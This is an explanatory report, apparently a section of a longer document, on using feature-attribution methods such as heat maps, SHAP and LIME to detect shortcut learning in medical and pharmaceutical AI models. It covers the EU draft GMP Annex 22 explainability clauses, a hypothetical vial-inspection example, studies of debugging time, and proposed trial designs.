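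Public documents also contain little evidence about bias. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported bias assessment for 91.3% of devices and no reported demographics of test patients for 95.5%. An outside researcher who suspects a shortcut therefore usually can't check for it using these documents, whether or not the company used attribution.

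### Should regulators require explanations?

DeGrave and colleagues concluded from their COVID-19 study that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using models in clinics. Their results support this, because a company that checks only a model's scores might release one that hardly uses signs of the disease.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue against such a requirement. They describe ways explanations fail and can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

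Babic and colleagues, whose 2021 article HealthExec summarises, go further and consider the enthusiasm for explainable AI in healthcare overstated. Where fair procedure matters most, they would use a model that people can understand from the start, even if it is less accurate. A short scoring rule with a term for "marker present" would make the shortcut obvious. Such models are practical for tables of patient data but much harder to build for X-rays, where a model has to find its own patterns in the pixels.

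Much of the disagreement is about who uses the explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues are concerned with decisions about individual patients, where a doctor has one heat map and no way to test it. A convincing map might make the doctor more likely to accept a wrong answer. A developer has thousands of maps, can rerun the model on altered images, and loses only a little time if a suspicion is wrong.

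The two sides agree on this second use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations "can and should be used to audit and monitor these systems" for flaws and biases. DeGrave and colleagues used them this way.

They still disagree about what a company should have to show before release, and the evidence so far raises problems for both positions. Validation can miss a shortcut that all the test hospitals share. But a company could easily comply with a rule that requires explanations and still learn nothing, as shown by the research groups that published a few COVID-19 heat maps and reported no shortcut. The user studies also suggest that reviewers given heat maps may not reject a faulty model.

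It would be more useful to require companies to list the features they suspect are spurious and report an intervention test, with a control, for each. The results would not depend on the accuracy of a heat map, which answers Ghassemi and colleagues' main objection. The tests would also check for shortcuts that work at every hospital, which external scores can miss. The rule would cover only listed features, so companies would still need to search for others during development, for example with heat maps.

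## What do Europe's draft rules for medicine manufacturing ask of attribution?

A draft EU guideline on making medicines would require manufacturers to record the features behind a model's decisions during its formal test, and to review those features before approving the results. Medical-device regulators, by contrast, let companies decide whether to use attribution.

*Good manufacturing practice*, or GMP, is the set of standards that medicine makers must follow so that every batch is fit for patients. The standards cover buildings, equipment, staff, records and testing, and government inspectors visit factories to check compliance.

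The EU publishes its GMP guidelines in Volume 4 of EudraLex, its collection of rules on medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on a new Annex 22 about AI and on revised texts about documentation and computerised systems. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) developed all three with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the FDA and the UK regulator were observers. Manufacturers outside the EU must also meet its GMP standards if they export there.

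### Which models the draft covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to machine-learning models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be *static* (it does not keep learning while in use) and *deterministic* (the same input always gives the same output).

A trained network that sorts good vials from damaged ones would normally qualify, but a chatbot or a model that keeps adjusting itself on the production line would not. Under the draft, companies should not use dynamic models, probabilistic models, generative AI or large language models in critical work. They may use generative AI for less critical tasks if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output suits the purpose.

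### What section 8 requires

Section 8 of the draft covers explainability. Under clause 8.1, the system should record which features in the test data contributed to a classification or decision, such as rejecting a product. Where applicable, the company should use feature attribution, such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps. Under clause 8.2, someone should review these features as part of approving the test results, to make sure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features". The clause adds "based on risk", which presumably means that a more dangerous use needs closer review.

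The words "where applicable" limit the choice of methods but not the duty to record features. The draft also mentions rejection only as an example. A company that kept heat maps only for rejected products could miss a spurious feature that makes the model accept damaged ones.

Section 8 is much less specific than the draft's rules on performance. For measures such as the share of defects detected, an expert in the process has to set acceptance criteria before the test begins. The draft has no matching rule for features, and it does not specify how many maps to review, who should review them, how to check the attribution method or whether to confirm a suspicion with an intervention test. Two companies could therefore look at the same maps and reach opposite decisions. A company can fill this gap by listing in its test plan the features it would consider inappropriate and the test it will run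 for each.

Reviewers can miss a fault when they check results one at a time. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of incidents at a drug company. The tool had learned from incidents at a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where reports lacked words such as "sterile", it rated every incident as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved the ratings one by one because each looked reasonable. They noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings across sites. Reviewers checking heat maps under clause 8.2 could make the same mistake, so grouping the maps by site and equipment would help.

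LIME's scores can vary between runs, so the company should save the attribution settings, including the random seed, to make the record reproducible.

Many manufacturers will buy inspection machines with models already built in. The draft makes no exception for these models, and the manufacturer still has to obtain and review the supplier's documentation. If the supplier gives no access to the network's internals, the manufacturer can use only attribution methods that work from outputs, such as LIME.

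### Who may look at the test images

The review in section 8 uses test data, which section 6 requires the company to keep from the people who built the model. If the company splits this data from a larger pool before training, the developers must never have had access to the test data. The company should control access, log every use and keep no copies elsewhere. It should also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times.

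Staff who have had access to the test data also should not train or tune the same model afterward (the draft calls tuning "validation"). If a company is too small to separate the two groups, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only together with a colleague who has not.

A developer who helps review the heat maps could therefore no longer correct the model alone. The company would do better to have a process expert and a data scientist who isn't building the model review the maps. It needs both because an expert in glass defects may not know that a heat map can mark a bright object that the model ignores.

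The draft also calls for close cooperation between process experts, quality staff and data scientists during both training and testing. They can cooperate on the intended use and the test plan without sharing test images, but keeping the findings separate is harder. If reviewers report that the model relies on a reflection, the developers learn something about the test data without opening the files. The draft restricts access to the data but does not address what developers can learn from reported findings.

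### A vial camera that detects a reflection

Inspecting injectable medicines is a likely use for such models. Manufacturers must check every filled container for particles, cracks and other defects. Gassenbauer (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, cites a 2023 survey of 172 manufacturing sites. About half of the sites still inspected by eye, and around 57% planned to move to automated inspection. Engineers choose which image features count as a defect in conventional machines, but a neural network learns its own features, so the company has to find out afterwards what they are.

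Suppose a company trains a network to reject cracked vials. Cracks are rare, so the developers crack some vials on purpose and photograph them on a workbench. They photograph the intact vials on the production line. A lamp above the bench leaves a bright reflection on the shoulder of nearly every cracked vial. The formal test uses other vials photographed in the same way:

| Where photographed | Cracked vials | Intact vials |
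|---|---|---|
| Workbench | 200 | 0 |
| Production line | 0 | 2,000 |

The reflection appears on 196 of the cracked vials and, because of stray light, on 20 of the intact ones. A model that rejects every vial with a reflection would detect 98% of the cracked vials and wrongly reject 1% of the intact ones. It would pass acceptance criteria that require detecting at least 95% of cracked vials and wrongly rejecting at most 2% of intact ones. On the production line, where the reflection appears on about 1% of vials whether or not they are cracked, the model would detect only about 1% of cracked vials.

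Under the draft, companies should also log a confidence score for each result and consider marking doubtful ones as "undecided". That would not help here, because a result based on a bright reflection could still get a high score.

The heat maps for the rejected vials mark the shoulder, although most of the cracks are near the base. This is a good reason to suspect that the model is using the reflection, but it isn't proof. A factory can test this more easily than a hospital can, because it can photograph the same object again. The company could photograph an intact vial under the lamp, then move the lamp so that the vial is equally bright but its shoulder has no reflection, and photograph it again. If the model rejects the vial only when the reflection is present, it is using the reflection.

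A reviewer could have found the problem from the table, without heat maps. Under the draft, test data should represent the intended use and cover relevant subgroups, such as different equipment. There are no photographs of cracked vials taken on the production line, so the test cannot measure how well the model finds cracks there. A reviewer who checked the subgroups first would not have let the test begin.

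### Finding the reflection at the formal test

If the fault is found during the formal test, the reviewers should not approve the results, even though the model met both numerical criteria. The company has to document, investigate and fully justify any deviation from the test plan and any failure to meet an acceptance criterion. If the plan includes a criterion such as "moving the lamp must not change the decision", the model has clearly failed it. If the plan has no such criterion, it is unclear whether an inappropriate feature counts as a deviation under the draft. The company would still have to explain how it dealt with the finding before it could approve the test.

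The investigators trace the reflection to the lamp. The developers photograph their training vials again on the production line and retrain the model, which then needs a new test. The draft requires a company that changes a tested model to fully justify any decision not to retest it, and that would be hard to do here.

If the company adds the 200 cracked test vials to the training data, it can't use them in the final test, even with new photographs, because the model would already have learned from the same cracks. The draft allows an exception when "features are independent" but does not explain what this means.

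If the company keeps the test vials out of training, it could photograph them on the production line and test the model on them again. The draft does not expressly forbid this. The loss of independence would be fairly small, because the lamp caused the fault, not the vials. It would be greater if the heat maps had highlighted a scuff left by the tool that cracked the glass. The developers would then have corrected the model for a fault in those particular vials, and they would need vials cracked in some other way to find out whether the correction works more generally.

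New test vials may be hard to get. If one vial in 10,000 cracks during normal production, the company would have to inspect about two million vials to collect 200 natural cracks.

### Finding it during development

Suppose a developer notices the reflection in heat maps of tuning images. There is no approved test plan to deviate from, and nobody outside the test team has seen the test vials. The developer can run the lamp test, take new photographs and retrain the model with the same colleagues. The company can then select and photograph its test vials after training, one of the two ways the draft suggests to keep test data independent.

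Section 8 applies only to testing, so it does not require this earlier check. But with the check, the developers could tell the process expert about the lamp before anyone approves the test plan, and the expert could add lighting to the conditions that the test must cover. The draft mentions a change in lighting as something to watch for once a model is in use. The formal review would still be needed, since it might find a feature that the developers missed.

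### Criticism and replies

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) commented on most parts of the draft but proposed no change to the two clauses on explainability, though some of its other objections affect them. For example, the draft defines a "feature" as a pattern in data that can be reduced to a simpler representation. ISPE (2025) calls this definition abstract and ambiguous, and would define a feature as a measurable property used as input to the model.

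The choice matters for images because heat maps show only locations. A scratch and a reflection in the same place would look alike, so a folder of heat maps may not be a complete record of the features under the draft's definition.

ISPE also wants the annex to state what regulators expect, not how companies should achieve it. ISPE does not apply this point to SHAP and LIME, but the same objection applies to a rule that names them. The draft gives them only as examples, so a company could probably use a better method. But companies and inspectors may still treat a SHAP plot as sufficient just because the guideline mentions SHAP.

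ISPE accepts the principle of independent test data but argues that the detailed rules may be very difficult to apply. It proposes deleting everything after the first sentence or so of section 6, including the rule about physical objects. That would make the heat-map review easier to staff but would also remove the clearest protection against testing a model on vials it was trained on.

Drapeau's criticism is about reliability. He accepts that SHAP and LIME can be useful for models whose inputs and outputs have a reasonably tractable relationship, but doubts that they would work for large language models. He also warns that when such a model generates an explanation of its answer, the explanation is just more output and may not describe the computation behind the answer. This is a strong argument against accepting such explanations as evidence for section 8, but it has little bearing on a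 vial classifier, which the draft covers and which doesn't generate them. For image classifiers, the more relevant problem is that heat maps can be wrong, as the earlier experiments showed.

The published replies from regulators deal with other parts of the draft. In Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, discusses requests for a section on training data and bias, and says the drafting group is considering how to respond. Such a section could matter more for the vial example than a change to section 8, because the fault began when the developers photographed cracked and intact vials in different places.

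### The position in December 2026

Annex 22 is not yet final, and Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft on November 4. EMA (2026) reported in February that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the Commission a final text. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected publication date.

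Much of the remaining debate is about which models to allow. Industry groups had asked for more flexibility on generative AI, and EMA held a workshop on this on June 30 and July 1, 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists its questions for the experts, none of which is about feature attribution. The questions cover adaptive and probabilistic models, human oversight, and *guardrails*, controls meant to prevent or catch a model's errors. One is whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to models whatever the controls.

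Cuddy says the group is deciding whether the text can stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider their impact and how to reduce the risks. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but the published draft still excludes generative AI.

Section 8 could stay unchanged for a vial classifier even if the final annex allows generative models. But if a model can give different answers to the same input, a record of the features behind one answer might not explain the next. The drafting group would then have to decide whether to require attributions over repeated runs or accept another kind of evidence.

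## Does checking attributions early save development time?

The claim that attribution saves time can mean at least three things. People may fix a faulty model faster when they see explanations of its predictions. Software that searches heat maps may reduce the hours people spend inspecting them. Finding a shortcut during development may spare a company a failed formal validation.

Researchers have timed people improving small text classifiers. There is less evidence about how many hours inspection takes, and none of the experiments below followed a regulated product through validation. Idahl and colleagues noted in 2021 that evaluations of explanations had mostly ignored how fast people detect a fault. Speed needs its own measurement because a method can help people find more faults and still take longer than ordinary testing.

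### Cleaning a text classifier in eleven minutes

Ribeiro and colleagues also timed non-experts as they repaired the researchers' faulty classifier of religious posts, which relied on names and header text. Each person saw LIME explanations for ten posts, each listing ten words, and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers then removed those words and retrained the classifier.

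In the first of three rounds, ten people produced ten classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, and five more worked on each of the resulting 50. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes over the three rounds. The cleaned classifiers did much better on the religious websites, which the participants had never seen.

Eleven minutes is short, but the experiment doesn't show how much time the explanations saved, because every participant saw them. A programmer without explanations might have done as well by quickly deleting all names and headers. The eleven minutes also exclude the time spent retraining the classifiers and collecting the 1,638 web pages used to measure the improvement. Repairing an X-ray model usually takes longer, because removing a marker from images is harder than removing a word from a vocabulary.

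### Better results per action, but not always per half-hour

A 2015 experiment gave 77 people, none with more than introductory programming experience, 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The program started with only ten labelled messages. The 37 people in the comparison group could only label more messages. The other 40 used EluciDebug, a version that showed which words had influenced each prediction. They could label messages and also add words, remove them or change their importance.

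The table uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, small set of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

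Each action with EluciDebug achieved about twice as much but took longer. People using it averaged about 108 actions in the half-hour (47 labels and 61 changes to words), compared with 182 labels in the other group, so the gain per action doesn't mean that they worked twice as fast.

The final scores are a better guide to speed because everyone had the same 30 minutes. EluciDebug's users scored higher when the program used a small set of words, but the people who had only labelled messages scored higher when the researchers recalculated the results using every word. Explanations could have a larger advantage where labelling takes longer. A message about hockey takes seconds to label, while an X-ray may take a radiologist several minutes.

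Neither group was looking for a spurious feature. EluciDebug's explanations were also exact, because its classifier multiplied word probabilities. A neural network's heat map may be wrong, and checking it takes extra time.

Industrial developers use attribution for debugging. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) draws on 36 interviews at Siemens, startups, research institutes and technical associations. Some data scientists traced errors with LIME, Grad-CAM and other heat maps, while others doubted that such methods could cope with complex models. The interviewees described model analysis as a repeated process that alternates with development, so the effort recurs with each new version. They also mentioned heavy computation and a shortage of people who could interpret the results, but the study does not report hours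 spent or saved.

### How much inspection time is there to save?

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each heat map. The 190 maps needed in the earlier film-review example would take about an hour and a half, so software could save very little time on a single check. But a team that repeats the review for ten diagnoses and ten versions of a model would spend about 160 hours.

Methods developed since SpRAy, such as Achara and colleagues' OSCAR, have automated more of this work, but preparing the labels and extra models that OSCAR needs takes up some of the time saved. Grouping can also fail, as it did on several of Delzer and Bender's datasets, and people then have to do the work themselves.

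A simpler way to save time is to review the images most likely to contain a shortcut. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) selected the training images on which a classifier was most confident, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than real signs of disease. They tested this on knee X-rays with a hospital tag planted on 50% of healthy knees and 2.5% of arthritic ones. The tag was on 56% of the selected images and 25% of randomly chosen ones, so a reviewer would need fewer than half as many images to see the same number of tags.

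Selecting images this way requires no labels for the tag and almost no extra computation. It may work less well for a rarer or weaker shortcut, because a classifier can also be confident about an image with obvious signs of disease.

### Heat-map review by AI models

Koebler and colleagues then gave the review itself to a vision-language model. The procedure has four steps:

1. An attribution method related to SHAP scores the pixels of each image.
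2. Software divides the image into seven regions according to where the positive scores lie.
3. The vision-language model looks at the image and its regions, reads a short description of the diagnosis, and comments on whether each region is relevant.
4. A language model turns the comments into a yes-or-no verdict for each region.

The verdicts then guide retraining with the "right for the right reasons" penalty described earlier. An expert has to write one description for each diagnosis but doesn't have to mark individual images.

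The accuracy of the verdicts on the knee X-rays varied greatly between AI models:

| AI model | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 87% |
| Qwen3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% |

The paper gives two definitions of verdict accuracy. One is the share of tag-containing regions that the AI model marks as spurious, and the other is the share of regions marked as spurious that contain the tag. A low value would mean missed tags under the first definition and false alarms under the second, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 avoided both kinds of error.

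The instructions also told the AI models that the letters L and R on the X-rays were spurious. The results therefore show that a good AI model can recognise a named shortcut in many heat maps, which would be useful once a developer suspects one, but not that it would recognise a shortcut nobody suspected. In a second test, on skin photographs, the instructions named bandages as the shortcut, and the reviewer also rejected regions outside the lesion that contained no bandage. This could help remove shortcuts that nobody has described, but only when the relevant area is easy to describe.

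Retraining with GPT-4o's verdicts raised accuracy on arthritic knees with tags from 3% to 19%, but the classifier still got most of these images wrong. A team that saved time on the review would still have needed a lot more time to fix the classifier.

Koebler and colleagues argue that their method greatly reduces human effort, but did not measure the hours people spent with and without it. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other measurements of the time people spend inspecting heat maps.

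Researchers who study image segmentation, the task of outlining objects, do measure human time. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews several such comparisons. In one, people needed 6.34 minutes per video by hand, 3.56 minutes with one assisted method, and 1.60 minutes with help from SAM2, a general segmentation model. Similar savings would reduce the time needed to check heat maps against outlines. But judging whether a highlighted object is spurious is harder than tracing its edge, so the figures don't apply to the whole review.

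### What would an avoided failure save?

A developer who finds a shortcut in tuning images has to confirm it, correct the data and retrain the model. If the company finds the same shortcut during formal validation, it also has to investigate the failure, collect new test data and repeat the test. For a rare disease, collecting the new test data alone could take many months. Avoiding this extra work could well be the largest saving from an early check, but none of the experiments above measured it.

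Whether checking attributions early saves time depends on whether validation would have revealed the shortcut. If all the test hospitals share the habit behind the shortcut, the model may pass validation despite relying on it. In that case, the early check adds work before release, but it may prevent harm to patients and an expensive correction later.

Removing a shortcut can even make a model fail its acceptance test. In the first example, the marker rule was right on 90% of images from the original hospitals, while the lung-based model was right on 85% of images from any hospital. If the test images came from the original hospitals and the acceptance criterion were 87%, only the model using the marker rule would pass. The company would have lost time despite improving its product, which is a reason to correct the test plan as well as the model.

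### When explanations slow people down

The clearest evidence that explanations can cost time comes from people who use a model's output, not from developers. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, studied three professional analysts who check online purchases for fraud. The analysts judged 500 transactions under each of seven conditions:

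| Information shown with the transaction | Average time per decision | Sent to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 79.2 seconds | 5.9% |
| Model's fraud score | 51.3 seconds | 2.2% |
| Score and Tree SHAP | 67.3 seconds | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 seconds | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 seconds | 2.6% |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 56.3 seconds | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 62.2 seconds | 1.6% |

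The fraud score made the analysts much faster. Adding explanations from Tree SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds, and adding explanations from TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for decision trees, slowed them by 14. The explanations did not reduce the money lost through wrong decisions, but the analysts felt more confident. Showing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp, slowed them by 11 seconds, so part of the delay from the explanations may be reading time.

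About 6 seconds of the 16-second difference came from sending more transactions to a senior analyst, rather than from time spent looking at the screen. The averages include an assumed ten minutes for each transaction sent, and the analysts sent about five more out of 500 with Tree SHAP than with the score alone. Tree SHAP was also the first explanation they saw, so they may still have been getting used to explanations.

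Unlike an analyst, who needs an answer for each transaction, a developer looks for a fault that recurs across many images. Fifteen extra seconds per image would hardly matter if the review prevented months of rework. A more relevant concern for developers is that explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions.

### Rejecting a model because it looks wrong

Developers may also waste time changing a sound model because its explanations contradict their expectations. Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*, registered a trial at Goethe University Frankfurt to test whether this happens. They planned to recruit up to 200 professional developers and give them ten days to build a model that predicts apartment prices from 5,090 German listings.

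The plan has four groups of 50 developers. Two groups get a tool that displays SHAP values, and two do not. Within each pair, one group sees the real feature names and the other sees disguised names, so that its developers can't have expectations about what a feature should do. If SHAP values lead to less accurate models only when the real names are visible, the developers' expectations are probably the reason.

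The trial was due to run in April 2025. Its registry entry, last updated that March, lists no results, and searches by title, author and topic found none. An earlier study by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) makes the concern plausible. Its participants included real-estate experts who estimated apartment prices using predictions that came with explanations. The explanations changed how people understood the task, but confirmation bias affected what they learned.

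The trial mainly measures the model's accuracy, the developers' expectations and their sense of ownership, so even its results would not show whether explanations save time. A drop in accuracy would also be hard to interpret. For example, the apartment data include the share of Green Party voters in an area, which a developer might reasonably distrust and remove. If the held-out listings come from the same collection as the training data, removing this feature could lower the measured accuracy even if it made the model more reliable in later years.

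### A break-even calculation

A team can estimate whether an early check is worth its time:

expected saving = *p* × *d* × (late repair − early repair) − cost of the check − expected cost of false alarms

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a shortcut and *d* is the chance that the check finds it if it exists. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- The chance of a shortcut is 30%.
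- A late repair takes 120 person-days and an early one takes 20.
- The check takes 8 person-days.
- There is a 50% chance of one false alarm, which takes 4 person-days to rule out, for an expected cost of 2.

If the check finds 60% of shortcuts, the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 − 8 − 2 = 8 person-days. If it finds only 20%, the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 − 8 − 2 = −4 person-days, which is a loss. The check breaks even when it finds a third of shortcuts.

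The user studies described earlier do not give a value for *d*, because most measured trust in a model, not whether a working team found the fault. A team could estimate its own *d* by planting shortcuts in copies of its model and asking colleagues who don't know about them to run the check.

The result also depends on what other tests the team runs. Suppose attribution finds 60% of shortcuts, but comparing accuracy between hospitals would have found two-thirds of those anyway. Attribution then raises the share of shortcuts found by only 20 percentage points, and the team again loses 4 person-days by using it. Attribution could add much more for rare or unrecorded features, which a comparison between hospitals is likely to miss.

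False alarms waste much more time if the team acts on them without an intervention test. If each one leads to 20 person-days of unnecessary data collection and retraining, the expected time lost to false alarms rises from 2 to 10 person-days. At a 60% detection rate, the expected saving then falls from 8 person-days to zero.

The calculation so far assumes that every missed shortcut leads to a late repair. If validation instead reveals only half of them and the rest never require any work, the expected late repair time per missed shortcut falls to 60 person-days. Even with 60% detection, the check then adds about 3 person-days of work on average. But in 9% of projects (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5), it finds a shortcut that validation would have missed, and many companies would accept 3 extra person-days for that.

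### A trial that could measure the saving

The most direct test would randomly assign real products to development with or without early attribution checks, then compare how many fail formal validation. If the checks reduced the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the trial would need about 200 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of 400 is more than twice the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024, according to the study mentioned earlier.

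A simulated project would be more practical. Each developer would receive the same medical images, a trained model and a deadline, and would submit a version of the model for mock formal validation. The test images would come from hospitals that don't share the shortcut. A developer whose model failed would have to wait for a new test set before trying again, and the delay would be based on how long real data collection takes.

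Researchers would randomly assign the developers to one of four groups:

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Images, accuracy scores and comparisons between hospitals |
| Heat maps | The same, plus heat maps of the model |
| Placebo maps | The same, plus heat maps of an untrained network |
| Automated search | The same, plus grouped heat maps and an AI reviewer |

The placebo group would show whether any benefit comes from the content of the heat maps or just from looking at the images more carefully. Amarasinghe and colleagues used random and irrelevant explanations for the same purpose. They also showed why realistic conditions matter. An earlier experiment with the same analysts found that explanations improved accuracy, but half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice. The mock projects should therefore include many sound models and some rare shortcuts,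 and the developers should not know which model they have.

The main result would be the total person-hours until a model passes validation, including time spent on false alarms, waiting for experts and repeating validation. Researchers should also record how often developers make a sound model worse and how often a faulty one passes, because a group could otherwise look efficient by submitting faulty models quickly.

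The number of developers needed depends on how much their times vary. A common approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

developers per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If working times have a standard deviation of 20 hours and the researchers want to detect a saving of 8 hours, they need 100 developers per group, or 400 in all. With 50 per group, as in the Frankfurt plan, they could reliably detect only savings of about 11 hours or more. They would need fewer people if each developer completed several projects, but they would have to vary the order of the tools, because someone who has found one hospital tag will probably look for another.
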